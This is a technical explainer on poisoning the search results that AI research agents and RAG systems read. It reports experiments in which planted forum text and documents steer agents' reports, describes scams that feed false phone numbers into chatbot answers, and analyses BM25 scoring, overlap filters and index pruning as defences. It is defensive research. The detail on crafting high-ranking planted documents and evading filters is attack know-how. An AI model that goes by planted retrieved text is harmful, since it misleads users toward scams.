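An attacker doesn't need a new page if an existing one accepts comments. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech simulated this attack on deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a report with citations. They used real pages and search rankings but posted nothing on the live web. Instead, their software intercepted search results on the way to the agent and altered the extract from a page that users can write on, usually a Reddit thread. It added a sentence recommending an invented business or product.

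For each of 11 topics, the researchers chose the user-written page that agent searches returned most often and altered it to name an invented business or product. They ran 176 questions through three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Depending on the agent, searches returned the altered page for 57% to 76% of the questions, and the final report named the invented business or product for 22% to 37%. The name never appeared when the altered page was not retrieved.

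The added text affected reports even when it was a small part of what the agents read. In a second test, the agents received whole discussion threads, and the planted passage made up at most 4% of the retrieved text. The reports still named the invention for 30% to 53% of the questions where the passage was retrieved. In the *PoisonedRAG* experiments, by contrast, planted texts filled most or all of the model's input.

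The attack was less effective on some topics. Questions about weight-loss supplements almost never returned the same user-written page twice, so there was no page worth altering, probably because health authorities' sites dominated the results. Questions about cryptocurrency did return the altered page, but the reports named the invented coin in no more than 30% of those cases. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models treat an unknown cryptocurrency with more caution than an unknown roadside-assistance company.

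After an early draft of the paper attracted publicity, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements said that people were already trying this on them. In response, the researchers ran another simulation with 460 questions adapted from such communities. The planted text was retrieved for 21.5% of the questions, and the agent's report named an invented compound for 10%.

### What honest documents change

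The field tests can't separate a planted page's chance of being found from its effect once found, because the researchers can't see inside the products. A laboratory test in Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* comes closer to separating the two. It ran two open-weight models as search agents on 641 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard questions that take several searches to answer. In the first version, the researchers inserted a planted document directly into the agent's search results, and about 80% of the answers then exactly matched the planted answer.

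The second version added one planted document per question to a collection of more than 100,000 clean ones, and the agent had to find it with an ordinary BM25 search. The larger model gave the planted answer to 22.9% of the questions. The figure was 18.5% when each question had three planted documents, each supporting only one fact from the question instead of all of them.

Most of the fall from 80% to 23% probably comes from the retrieval condition. If the agent accepted planted documents at the same rate in both versions, it must have found them for only about 29% of the questions in the second. For the rest, either clean documents would have filled the top-k or the agent's queries would not have matched the planted text. Alternatively, the agent may have found planted documents more often but relied on clean ones. Salesforce did not publish the exposure figures needed to tell which happened.

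Clean documents did much less to correct the agent once it had found a planted one. In the first version, accuracy fell almost to zero. The agent also made fewer searches and reported more confidence in its answer, so it stopped when another search might have turned up a contradiction. The larger model recovered slightly when the planted document appeared in the fourth or fifth search, after it had read other material.

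Neither percentage transfers directly to another system, because these questions are unusually hard. The larger model answered only 21.9% of them correctly even with a clean collection. An agent answering an easy question from several good sources has more evidence to contradict a false document. Salesforce also uses the results to promote its own security product, although the post describes the method in enough detail to judge it.

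### Why invented subjects are easier to influence

The obvious explanation is a lack of competition, which applies to both conditions for a successful attack. If a question contains an invented word, the planted pages may be the only ones in the index that contain it, so a word-based search has nothing else to rank as highly. The model has also learned nothing about the subject in training that might contradict the pages.

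Several results suggest that planted pages reach AI answers more often when few other sources cover the topic. In Liu and colleagues' test, articles about an existing debate did far worse than those about an invented concept. Guerra and colleagues attached a made-up claim to a heavily reported story, the Epstein files, and that page appeared in 11.1% of answers, about a third of the average rate. Their paper also cites research by Alyukov and colleagues, who attributed the appearance of Kremlin-linked sites in chatbot answers to a shortage of other sources rather than to the volume of propaganda.

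But Liu and colleagues' invented product doesn't fit as well, because seven of the ten AI products didn't cite it in the first week, even though nothing existed about it before the test. This may be because of the questions the researchers asked. They began by asking for a definition of the concept, which only their own articles could supply. But they asked whether the product suited a purpose, how it compared with others and whether to buy it, and such questions can also bring up pages about real products. The researchers don't claim to know the cause, because the subject, the competition and the kind of question all changed together.

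The Cornell results are stronger evidence against the simple explanation, because best restaurants and cancelling a cable contract are widely covered subjects. In these cases the attacker benefits from a page that already ranks well, and the thousands of other pages on the subject don't help if a search returns the same thread for most versions of the question. The risk seems to depend on how many independent, reliable pages a search returns for the particular question, and on whether strangers can edit any of them.

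A product can also reject a planted page even when few other pages cover its subject. The Decoder reported that Google's AI Overview presented "Kyloren syndrome", a condition from a parody paper, as a medical fact and displayed the paper as its source. Perplexity did not cite the paper, and ChatGPT's search described it as satire. All three products could have found the same page, but the reporters describe only single answers, which might differ on another day.

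A second invented disease shows how hard it can be to tell whether a chatbot retrieved a claim or learned it in training. Almira Osmanovic Thunström posted fake preprints about an eye condition called bixonimania. In an interview in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she listed the clues she had left, including a university that doesn't exist and a statement that the whole paper was made up. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity still presented the condition as real, according to NDTV, and a study in *Cureus* cited the preprints. The answers began to change after she wrote about the experiment. That suggests the chatbots were retrieving pages, because their searches would then find the new articles, but a model could also have learned the claim in training and been corrected later.

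### False phone numbers and fake shops

In September 2026 the Israeli security researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz published an investigation of a scam known as Dark Sourcery. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), scammers make thousands of posts a day on social media and on government and university websites, giving false customer-service numbers for well-known companies. Someone who asks ChatGPT, Gemini or Google's AI Overview about cancelling a flight may get one of these numbers, which leads to a professional-sounding call centre that charges far more than the airline would.

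The researchers found active attacks on 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. They counted the brands targeted, which doesn't show how many customers were misled or how many answers were wrong. The scammers keep publishing new posts, and the researchers found that archived copies continue to supply the false numbers after a site deletes the original. Both facts suggest that the scammers rely on retrieval. Even for a well-known airline, there may be few good pages that give the phone number for a particular task.

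Google told the researchers that misleading AI answers fall outside its programme for rewarding reports of security flaws. OpenAI closed their report because it could not reproduce the results, saying that a model's answers vary. But an attack can benefit a scammer even if it works only some of the time. In Liu and colleagues' test, ChatGPT cited a planted article in 7 of 20 answers, so someone who asked only once would probably have seen nothing wrong. Both companies acknowledged Liu and colleagues' report and said they would consider its recommendations.

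People have also reportedly lost money. *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) describes travellers who lost thousands of dollars to fake call centres whose numbers Google had displayed. In June 2026, TechSpot's *PSA* reported that the scam-checking service Ask Silver had found fake shopping sites in ChatGPT's answers. These cases show that the harm is real, but they come from victims and from investigators who went looking for it, so they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

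### How common this is

Nobody outside the companies knows how often planted pages influence ordinary answers. The experiments measure what happens when someone asks about a subject on which a page has been planted, but most questions are about other subjects. Planted pages could therefore succeed 31% of the time on invented subjects and still influence very few answers overall. Researchers would need a representative sample of users' questions to estimate the overall rate, and the companies keep those questions private.

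They would also have to recognise a planted page. An answer shows the address of its source but not who wrote the page or whether anyone paid for it. *GEOHunter* (2026), which maps a network of commercial placements and questions nine AI assistants about them, infers, but does not directly observe, that the accounts were working together. Liu and colleagues found 13 companies advertising such services, some claiming hundreds of clients, but did not verify those claims. The percentages Liu and colleagues report come from a few weeks in spring 2026 and may change as the products do.

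An operator can at least count how many of an agent's citations lead to pages that anyone can edit or post on. Zhang and colleagues did this for two commercial agents, using their 176 questions. Such pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations and 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's. Most of these pages were presumably not planted, and an agent can read a page without citing it, so the figures indicate how much opportunity attackers have, not how often they have used it.

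## How an inverted index scores a planted document

Whether a search returns a planted document depends first on the document's score. Unlike Google, a company's document store may rank on the text alone, using BM25, vectors or both. BM25 dates from the 1990s, but people still build new systems on it. In *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Meta describe an agent that adds likely search terms to a question and then runs a single BM25 search. The agent ranked documents better, on average over ten public collections, than the vector retrievers and other search agents they compared it with.

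### The BM25 formula

Zobel and Moffat give a standard version of the formula. In slightly simpler notation, the software calculates three numbers for each word of the query and each document that contains it:

- Rarity = ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))
- K = k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / A)
- Frequency weight = (k₁ + 1) × f / (K + f)

An inverted index scores a document by multiplying each query word's rarity by its frequency weight and adding up the results. A word that appears twice in the query counts twice.

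N is the number of documents in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word. The word occurs f times in the document being scored, L is that document's length, and A is the average document length. The other two symbols, k₁ and b, are settings. Zobel and Moffat use k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75, and Elastic gives the same values as the defaults in its widely used search software, Elasticsearch.

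The index holds nearly everything the formula needs. The number of postings in a word's list gives n, each posting gives f, and the software stores document lengths separately. The software often skips parts of the lists to save time, but the ranking is still meant to follow these scores. Words outside the query affect the score only by making the document longer.

Rarity gives more weight to words that few documents contain. In a collection of a million documents, a word found in 100 of them has a rarity of about 9.2, and a word found in 100,000 has a rarity of about 2.2. A match on the rarer word therefore counts for about four times as much.

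Under the textbook formula, a word found in exactly half the documents has a rarity of zero, and a more common word has a negative rarity. This can happen in a small store on a single subject. Adding a planted fourth document to the three-line store from earlier puts "refund" in two of the four documents and "period" in three, so their rarities are 0 and −0.85. A document would then lose points for matching the query on "period". Lucene, the open-source library that Elasticsearch is built on, avoids this by adding 1 inside the logarithm, as Yang and colleagues explain, which changes the two values to 0.69 and 0.36.

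The frequency weight depends on how often the word occurs and how long the document is:

| Times the word occurs | Half the average length | Average length | Twice the average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.38 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 1.91 | 1.77 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 2.05 | 1.96 | 1.82 |

The weight never reaches 2.2, however often the word occurs. In a document of average length, ten occurrences count for less than twice as much as one. The weight is limited because a few mentions already show what a document is about, so further mentions add little evidence. The limit also makes BM25 much less vulnerable than early search engines to pages that repeat the same keyword.

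Repeating a whole text doesn't help much either, because the document gets longer too. A document of half the average length that contains the word once has a weight of 1.26. A document made of four copies of that text contains the word four times, but is twice the average length, so its weight is only 1.44.

### Why a short page can outrank a thorough one

Suppose a retailer's store holds a million documents and someone searches for "refurbished refund period". "Refurbished" is in 1,000 of the documents, "refund" in 10,000 and "period" in 100,000, so their rarities are 6.9, 4.6 and 2.2. The counts are invented, but the scores follow from the formula:

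| Document | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three words once | Average | 13.7 |
| "Refund" and "period" ten times each, "refurbished" never | Average | 13.3 |
| Each of the three words once | Half the average | 17.2 |
| "Refurbished" twice, "refund" five times, "period" twice | Twice the average | 16.9 |

A document that mentions every query word once scores higher than one that repeats two of them ten times, because "refurbished" alone contributes half of the 13.7. Including a query's rare words usually matters more than repeating words.

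The last row of the table could be the retailer's full returns policy, and the row above it a short notice with a sentence about refurbished goods. The notice scores slightly higher, although the policy uses the query's words nine times. The notice would score the same if it gave the wrong refund period or came from a customer's email instead of the policy wiki.

The order depends on the settings. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of 18 retrieval datasets, used k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4, which reduce the effect of document length. With those values, the policy scores 17.6 and the notice 15.1. Lowering b therefore makes it harder for a short planted document to rank, but it also helps long documents that touch on many subjects, and a planted document can be long. An operator should test any such change on real user questions first.

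Many systems score a document's title separately and give a match there several times the weight of a match in the body. This usually improves results, because a title tends to name the document's subject. But whoever writes a planted document normally writes its title too, and can fill it with words from the queries they want it to rank for.

Because a BM25 score is a sum, an operator can also add a fixed bonus for documents from the policy wiki, much as a web search engine can add points for links. In this example, a bonus of 1 would put the policy back above the notice. Choosing a bonus that works for every query is hard. When a query contains only common words, all the scores are low, and the same bonus might lift a barely relevant wiki page above a support note that answers the question.

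### A test on 623 queries

Sung and colleagues tested the effect of documents written to match a query in two real collections from BEIR, SciFact (the 5,183 scientific documents mentioned earlier) and NFCorpus (3,633 medical documents). For each of 300 SciFact queries and 323 NFCorpus queries, they planted between one and five documents that contained the query's full wording.

In the main test they attacked one query at a time, so the five planted documents made up 0.10% of SciFact or 0.14% of NFCorpus. They kept the rarity values and average document length from the clean collection, so any change in the results came from competition with the planted documents. In a live index, planted documents would also make the query's words slightly less rare. If a word appeared in five SciFact documents, planting five more that contain it would lower its rarity value from 6.8 to 6.2 for both genuine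 and planted documents.

With BM25, five planted documents per query had these effects:

| Collection | Planted documents | nDCG@10 | Target exposure | Queries with a relevant document in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | None | 0.662 | 0% | 80.0% |
| SciFact | Five | 0.255 | 100% | 74.0% |
| NFCorpus | None | 0.308 | 0% | 67.8% |
| NFCorpus | Five | 0.181 | 87.6% | 61.9% |

The SciFact result is close to what we would expect if the planted documents took the first five places. Thakur and colleagues report that a SciFact query has only 1.1 relevant documents on average. Moving a relevant document from rank 1 to rank 6 reduces its contribution to nDCG from 1 to 0.36. If all the relevant documents had started at rank 1, the score would have fallen from 0.662 to about 0.24. The relevant document usually stayed in the top ten, but below five planted ones.

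Exposure was lower on NFCorpus, probably because its queries are short, averaging 3.3 words, and have many relevant documents, averaging 38.2. A word that occurs once weighs at most 1.69, even in the shortest possible document, while a word that occurs five times in a document of average length weighs 1.77. For a query of one or two words, ten genuine documents may repeat those words often enough to outscore a planted one.

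Sung and colleagues then tested which part of a planted document made it rank. They compared documents containing only the query with documents that also contained an instruction aimed at a language model, harmless filler, or extracts from unrelated documents in the collection. With BM25, the extra text had little effect on the results. Adding the instruction left nDCG@10 unchanged on SciFact and raised it by 0.004 on NFCorpus, so the attack did slightly less damage there.

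Under the BM25 formula, added words that are not in the query contribute nothing to the score and can only lower it by making the document longer. The average SciFact document has 214 words and the average query has 12. In a 12-word document, one occurrence of a query word has a weight of 1.63. Adding 50 other words would lower that to 1.41, still well above the 1.00 it would have in a document of average length. In the shopping-assistant test by Yin and colleagues, text added to steer the model could weaken a description's match with the query, but Sung and colleagues' planted documents kept the query's full wording, so the instruction barely lowered their scores. An operator therefore can't rely on BM25 to rank documents with hidden instructions lower.

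The extra text had a larger effect when the search used vectors. Sung and colleagues tested latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older method that derives vectors from the words documents share, and a hybrid search that merges LSA's ranking with BM25's. On NFCorpus, adding the instruction raised nDCG@10 by 0.045 with LSA and by 0.038 with the hybrid. Unrelated extracts also changed the rankings, so the effect isn't specific to malicious instructions.

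The attack also worked on BGE-small, a more recent encoder. Planted documents containing only the query reached 100% exposure on both collections and cut nDCG@10 from 0.713 to 0.269 on SciFact and from 0.345 to 0.137 on NFCorpus. Adding the instruction made almost no difference on SciFact (nDCG@10 of 0.271) and weakened the attack on NFCorpus (0.205), although exposure there was still 98.8%. Repeating the query's words mattered most for this encoder too, even though it compares meanings.

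As on SciFact, extra planted documents mainly affected ranking quality. In the hybrid search on NFCorpus, increasing the planted documents per query from one to five raised exposure only from 88.9% to 91.0% but lowered nDCG@10 from 0.230 to 0.160.

In a separate test, the researchers planted five documents for every query at once, so that planted documents made up 22% of SciFact. BM25 returned an average of 6.2 planted documents in the top ten, more than the five written for each query, because some written for other queries also matched. Only 55% of the queries still had a relevant document in the top ten. Target exposure doesn't count planted documents written for other queries, so an operator who suspects a large attack should count all planted documents in the results.

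These tests favor the attacker because the researchers wrote each planted document for one known query and did not disguise it. No model wrote answers, so the study covers only the retrieval condition.

### Knowing only part of the query

A real attacker often has to guess how people will word a question, and an agent may reword it before searching. Sung and colleagues therefore also planted documents that contained only two or four words of each query, picked at random. They left out very short words and common ones such as "the", and any word that did not occur in the clean collection. These are the results for the hybrid search with five planted documents per query:

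| Queries | Usable words per query | Share of them in two words | Target exposure | Share of them in four words | Target exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, all 300 | 8.3 | 27.8% | 50.7% | 55.3% | 94.0% |
| SciFact, 162 with at least eight usable words | 10.6 | 19.9% | 39.5% | 39.7% | 89.5% |
| NFCorpus, all 323 | 2.5 | 80.5% | 84.8% | 97.4% | 90.1% |

The long SciFact queries are a better test of partial knowledge than the NFCorpus queries, many of which have only one or two usable words. With a fifth of the usable words, the attacker reached 39.5% of the SciFact queries, and with two-fifths, 89.5%. On NFCorpus, two words were enough for 84.8% exposure, but two words covered everything usable in 57.6% of the queries, and four words did so in 90.7%.

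An attacker's document can rank well with only a few of the query's words because genuine documents rarely contain all the words of a long query either. A short document with two rare query words can outscore a long one with four common ones. The choice of words matters because two picked at random may both be common.

These figures suggest that rewording a query gives only partial protection, because a reworded question usually keeps names and technical terms, which tend to be the rare words. Meta's agent also adds words that a relevant document is likely to contain, after checking how many documents in the index contain each one. A planted document that matched only the user's wording would score nothing for the added words, but one on the right subject would probably contain some of them. The paper measures how well the agent finds relevant documents and does not measure its resistance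 to planted ones.

### Filters that look for the query's words

If planted documents rank well because they repeat the query, one defence is to reject documents that match it too closely. Sung and colleagues tested a filter that scores each document by the share of the query's words it contains, weighted by rarity. The filter works down a list of 50 candidates, rejecting any that score at or above a set threshold, until ten have passed.

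At a threshold of 0.95, the filter removed every document planted with the full query. The researchers acknowledge that this was bound to happen, because the filter removes documents that contain nearly all of the query. It also made retrieval worse on clean collections. In the hybrid search, nDCG@10 fell only from 0.465 to 0.440 on SciFact, but it halved on NFCorpus, from 0.267 to 0.134. The attack without the filter lowered the NFCorpus score less, to 0.160. By this measure, the filter did more damage there than the attack, and the loss would occur even without an attack. nDCG doesn't measure the filter's benefit, which is keeping planted documents away from the model.

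Legitimate documents repeat a question's words because they cover the same subject. A refund policy almost always contains the word "refund", and a help page often uses the customer's question as its heading. Nearly every document that answers the two-word query "refund period" contains both words, so the filter rejects it. Legitimate and planted documents are easier to tell apart when the query is longer. A relevant abstract might contain five of a query's eight words, while a document planted with the full query contains all eight.

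The real loss may be somewhat smaller than the benchmark suggests. Thakur and colleagues warn that some datasets in BEIR favour word matching, because the people who built them often used it to find the documents they then judged. A relevant document in different words may never have been judged, so it counts as irrelevant when the filter lets it through. But this is unlikely to explain the whole loss on NFCorpus, since most documents that answer a two-word query contain both words.

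The filter did worse against planted documents that contained only four of the query's words. A threshold of 0.40 cut exposure to 5.3% on SciFact and 0.3% on NFCorpus, but it also left clean nDCG@10 at 0.082 and 0.065, which would make the search nearly useless. At 0.95, exposure was 78.0% on SciFact and 22.3% on NFCorpus. Exposure was lower on NFCorpus because four words are usually the whole query there. No single threshold worked well on both collections.

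The researchers also reordered the results with maximal marginal relevance, a method that pushes down documents similar to those already chosen. On SciFact this raised nDCG@10 under attack from 0.183 to 0.234, so it reduced some of the crowding. But exposure stayed at 100% on SciFact and 91.0% on NFCorpus. The method starts with the highest-ranked document, and even one planted document counts as exposure.

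A narrower filter can reject fewer legitimate documents. As part of the TRIS defence, Munir and colleagues compare the question only with a document's opening words, looking for shared words and shared sequences of two or three words. A document that uses the question's vocabulary elsewhere would pass. On Natural Questions, a set of real search questions answered from Wikipedia, this filter alone cut the success rate of a PoisonedRAG-style attack from 67% to 4% and took about 8 milliseconds per query. It would probably reject a help page that opens with the customer's question, though, and such pages are more common in a support store than in Wikipedia.

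When the attacker reworded the question, the filter removed only 0.01 documents per query on average, and 4.97 of the five planted documents still reached the top 50 in a vector search. Even with another of the defence's checks switched on, the attack succeeded 32% of the time.

Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, measured how far one can get by looking for the question word for word. They built this filter as a yardstick for published defences, with the number of shared words as a tie-breaker, and tried it on planted texts made by PoisonedRAG's method. For the general collection they used the original texts, with and without the question. The filter examined the top ten results of a vector search for 40 questions per collection:

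| Collection | Planted texts missed | Genuine documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| General (Natural Questions) | 0% | 2.5% |
| General, without the question in the planted texts | 88.2% | 2.3% |
| Medical | 0% | 0.5% |
| Financial | 0.9% | 29.8% |
| Legal | 7.7% | 2.9% |

This simple filter looks almost perfect on the general and medical collections. On the financial collection, it caught nearly all the planted texts but also flagged almost a third of the genuine documents, perhaps because questions about a company's accounts take their wording from the accounts. The filter fails when the planted texts don't contain the question, and 93% of those texts still reached the results for their question. That figure comes from a vector search, and BM25 might return fewer of them because it depends on shared words.

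These results cast doubt on some published defences. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 evaluations and confirmed that eight used planted text containing the question. A defence that does well in such a test may be detecting only the repeated question. For example, their version of RAGuard, a published filter, missed 19.1% of the planted texts when they contained the question and 76.3% when they did not. Twelve of the 21 evaluations did not report how many genuine documents the defence would reject at the setting its designers use. An operator choosing a filter needs that number, ideally measured on their own documents.

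### Keyword density and spam scores

Search engines have long used keyword density, the share of a page's words that are keywords, to detect spam. Unlike overlap, density depends on the page's length. A 1,000-word policy that mentions "refund" and "period" once each covers the whole query, but its density is only 0.2%.

*FlippedRAG* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the density of the question's words in a collection of texts on controversial topics. Density averaged 4.39% in clean documents and 18.39% in documents that contained the whole question, as PoisonedRAG's do. In the densest stretch of 20 words, the figures were 10.0% and 52.9%. But documents altered by the paper's own attack, which raises the rank of texts that take one side, averaged only 6.35%. Documents altered by GARAG, another published attack, averaged 4.39%, the same as clean documents.

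These numbers make a threshold hard to choose. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) treats a density of 5% or more as a sign of manipulation, which is barely above the clean average that Chen and colleagues found. In a collection like theirs, many genuine documents would probably exceed that threshold. Short documents are especially likely to be flagged by mistake. The genuine refund policy in the three-line store has ten words, three of which are "refund" or "period", so its density for the query "refund period" is 30%.

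Density also depends on having a question to compare with, so an operator who wants to check documents before indexing them has to guess what people will ask. A spam score can avoid this by judging whether a document's own word counts look manipulated. Chen and colleagues tested one at several thresholds:

| Threshold | PoisonedRAG documents flagged | FlippedRAG documents flagged | Clean documents flagged |
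|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 67.5% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| 0.25 | 88.8% | 9.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.20 | 98.0% | 24.8% | 7.2% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 76.7% | 41.6% |

At a threshold of 0.20, the score flags nearly all the PoisonedRAG documents and 7.2% of the clean ones. Planted documents are normally rare, so deleting everything flagged would do far more harm than good. In a store of 100,000 documents with five planted ones, this threshold would flag about 7,200 genuine documents along with the five.

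The score is more useful for deciding which new documents a person should read. If the same rates held for the kitchen-appliance company's 1,200 support tickets a week, a threshold of 0.20 would send about 86 genuine tickets to a reviewer each week, or a little over four hours' work at three minutes each. A threshold of 0.30 would send about four, but would miss a third of the documents that repeat a whole question and nearly all of those altered by FlippedRAG.

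## How posting lists are ordered and shortened

A high score helps a planted document only if the search software calculates it. A common word can have millions of postings, and nearly all of those documents match the query too weakly to reach the top ten, so search engines use shortcuts to avoid scoring them. Some shortcuts don't change the results, but others can leave out a document that full scoring would have returned, and these tend to favour some kinds of document over others.

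In an ordinary word-based index, both kinds apply only to documents that contain at least one of the query's words, because the lists the software reads contain no others.

### Six documents on one list

Suppose six documents in a retailer's store contain the word "refund":

| Document | Times "refund" occurs | Length | Weight for "refund" | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Returns policy | 5 | Twice the average | 1.55 | 1.0 |
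| 2. Delivery guide | 1 | Average | 1.00 | 0.8 |
| 3. Customer's support ticket | 2 | Half the average | 1.60 | 0.2 |
| 4. Planted page | 5 | Half the average | 1.91 | 0.1 |
| 5. Warranty terms | 1 | Twice the average | 0.71 | 0.9 |
| 6. Refund help page | 2 | Average | 1.38 | 0.7 |

The weight is BM25's frequency weight, which is enough to rank the documents for a one-word query. The retailer set each quality score in advance, from 0 to 1, based on who wrote the document and who can edit it. The planted page's quality score is close to 0, but if the software ranks all six documents by weight alone, that page comes first, the ticket second and the returns policy third.

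### Shortcuts that change only the speed

The simplest way to order a posting list is by document number, from 1 to 6. The software can add a new document at the end of each list. Because every list has the same order, the software can read the lists for several words side by side and finish scoring one document before starting the next. A document's place on the list does not affect its score.

The software can save time by skipping documents that can't make the top results. In the million-document store from the previous section, 10,000 documents contain "refund" (rarity 4.6) and 100,000 contain "period" (rarity 2.2). BM25's frequency weight never reaches 2.2, so "period" can add at most about 4.8 to any score. Once the software has found ten documents that score more than that, a document with "period" but not "refund" can't reach the top ten. There are at least 90,000 such documents,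 and the software can skip any it has not yet scored. From then on, it checks the "period" list only for documents that are also on the "refund" list.

This method is called MaxScore. A related method, WAND, also stores an upper limit for each list. It adds up the limits of the lists that could contain the next documents, then skips to the first document whose total score could beat the tenth-best so far.

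Block-max versions store a limit for each block of postings, often about 128 per block, which allows larger jumps. Suppose the six-document list has blocks of two, and a search for "refund" returns the best two documents. The software scores documents 1 to 4 and finds that the top two are the planted page at 1.91 and the ticket at 1.60. The highest weight in the last block is 1.38, which is below 1.60, so the software skips documents 5 and 6. Scoring all six documents would have returned the same two.

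Deshpande and Sundararaman (2026) explain in *Hierarchical BM25* that a method is rank-safe if it always returns exactly the documents with the highest scores. MaxScore, WAND and their block-max versions are rank-safe in their exact form. They neither help nor hinder a planted document, so an operator worried about index poisoning can leave them on.

Exact skipping may save less time for AI systems than for people. Deshpande and Sundararaman of IBM say RAG systems commonly send queries of 16 to 32 words, while the designers of these methods had web searches of two to five words in mind. In their collection of a billion documents, 39 million contained at least one word of an 8-word query, and 148 million at least one word of a 32-word query. Engines also differ in how much they skip. Lucene has a block-max version of MaxScore, but the compressed word index in Qdrant, a search database, scores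 every posting, according to Venturini's *The abc index* (2026).

### Keeping the strongest matches

Other shortcuts are not rank-safe, and no published study appears to have measured how they affect planted documents. Sung and colleagues come closest, but they compared scoring methods and did not vary how the lists were ordered or shortened. The effects on the planted page in this example are therefore inferred from how each design works.

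A posting list can order documents by how often they contain the word, from most to least. Ordering them from highest to lowest weight is better because weight also accounts for document length. This is called impact ordering, because the weight is the document's precomputed contribution to the score. The returns policy and the planted page tie for first place by count, while impact ordering puts the documents in the order 4, 3, 1, 6, 2, 5.

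The software reads each posting list from the top and stops after a set number of postings, when the weights fall below a threshold, or when time runs out. Zobel and Moffat report that rounding the weights to between 10 and 30 levels does not make the results worse. The main drawback of ordering lists by weight is that updates take more work, because the software can no longer add a new document at the end of a list.

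If the software stops after three postings, it scores the planted page, the ticket and the returns policy but never reaches the help page. With longer queries, stopping early can also remove a document that matches every word moderately well. A document that is fourth on two lists may have a higher total score than one that is first on one list and absent from the other.

Champion lists make the same kind of cut in advance. For each word, the software stores the r documents with the highest weights, and a search considers only documents on the champion list of at least one query word. With r = 3, the champion list for "refund" again contains documents 4, 3 and 1. The search could still consider the help page if it is on the champion list of another query word.

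The textbook chapter *Computing scores in a complete search system* (2009) advises making r large compared with the number of results needed. Index poisoning is another reason to do so. If three planted pages had the highest weights for "refund", they would fill a champion list of three, and a search for that word could no longer find the returns policy. Under full scoring, the policy would come fourth or fifth, and an agent that reads five passages would still see it.

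Recent systems shorten posting lists in similar ways. *Compact and Efficient Indexes for Learned Sparse Retrieval* (Nardini, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Seismic, a fast index for learned sparse retrieval, sorts each list by weight and discards the postings that would contribute least. Seismic divides the rest into blocks of similar documents and scores a block's documents in full only if a summary of the block looks promising. Nardini and colleagues replace the summary with one typical document from the block. This saves memory, but the search may skip a block that contains a much better match than its typical document, so they loosen the rule for skipping. Unusual documents, genuine or planted, are the most likely to be missed.

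### Keeping the most trusted documents

The software can instead arrange every list by quality score, which gives the order 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, 4. If it stops after three, it scores the returns policy, the warranty terms and the delivery guide. The planted page comes last and is never scored, despite having the best word match:

| Rule for keeping three documents | Documents kept | Result for the planted page |
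|---|---|---|
| Highest weight | 4, 3, 1 | Ranks first |
| Highest quality | 1, 5, 2 | Not scored |
| Highest sum of weight and quality | 1, 6, 2 | Not scored |

Cutting by quality alone also removes the refund help page, which is probably more useful than a delivery guide that mentions refunds once. The last row avoids this by adding weight and quality together, a design that *Computing scores in a complete search system* calls a global champion list. Dividing each weight by 2.2 puts it on the same scale as quality and gives totals of 1.70 for the policy, 1.33 for the help page, 1.25 for the delivery guide and 0.97 for the planted page. If quality counted for half as much, the planted page would replace the delivery guide in third place, so the protection depends on how much importance the operator gives to quality.

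On the web, the quality score can come from PageRank. Zobel and Moffat describe a search that reads lists in PageRank order and stops as soon as it finds enough pages containing all the query's words. The operator of a document store can instead set scores from provenance, such as which team owns a folder and who can edit it. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) lists a similar defence, RAGRank, which adds evidence of a source's authority to the retrieval score.

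A quality score protects the index only if people who plant documents can't raise it. Some systems base the score partly on how often users click a result, so anyone who can search can influence it. Other scores depend on the document's source. If any employee can edit the policy wiki and every wiki page scores 1.0, a planted page there passes the quality cut and then ranks first because its words match the query. New documents are also a problem, because a genuine recall notice from a new supplier starts with no more reputation than a planted page.

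### Deleting weak postings

Static pruning permanently removes postings from the index, which makes it smaller as well as faster to search. One version shortens each word's list. If the retailer deletes every "refund" posting with a weight below 1.5, documents 1, 3 and 4 remain, and no search can find the help page through that word until someone rebuilds the index. Another version keeps only the most important words in each document. The warranty terms would probably keep "warranty" and "repair" but lose "refund". Both versions favour postings with high weights, so a short planted page on a single subject is likely to keep its main words under either.

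Pruning can remove passages from the top search results with little change in the usual quality measures. Song, Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Static Pruning Across Sparse Retrieval Regimes*, tested 1,140 configurations of three engines with learned sparse retrieval. In one test on 8.8 million web passages, they kept only the heaviest words in each passage, enough to make up half of its total weight. The index shrank from 8.15 to 1.53 gigabytes, and a search took 11.7 milliseconds instead of 70.1. The quality measure nDCG@10 fell only from 0.449 to 0.443, but about 7% of the passages that belonged in the top ten were missing.

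Song and colleagues found that nDCG@10 stopped improving on all three engines once the index returned somewhere between 85% and 95% of the correct top ten. They suggest pruning up to that point, which makes sense if the aim is fast search with good average quality. But an operator who checks only nDCG won't see which documents are missing, and one of them may be the only authoritative source on, for example, a company's refund period. Comparing the pruned index's top ten with full scoring on a sample of questions would show which documents were lost.

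A search can also ignore documents that contain too few of the query's words. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Effectiveness of SPLADE Models on Billion-Scale Web Document Title*, tested this on nine billion page titles at the Korean search company NAVER. Requiring a title to match 40% of the query's words cut search time by more than 60% and kept over 94% of the retrieval quality. Requiring 80% cut the time from 1.2 seconds to 0.18 seconds, but the quality score fell from 0.76 to 0.21. A planted document that repeats the whole query, like those of Sung and colleagues, passes at any threshold. The rule mainly removes documents that are worded differently from the query, including genuine answers.

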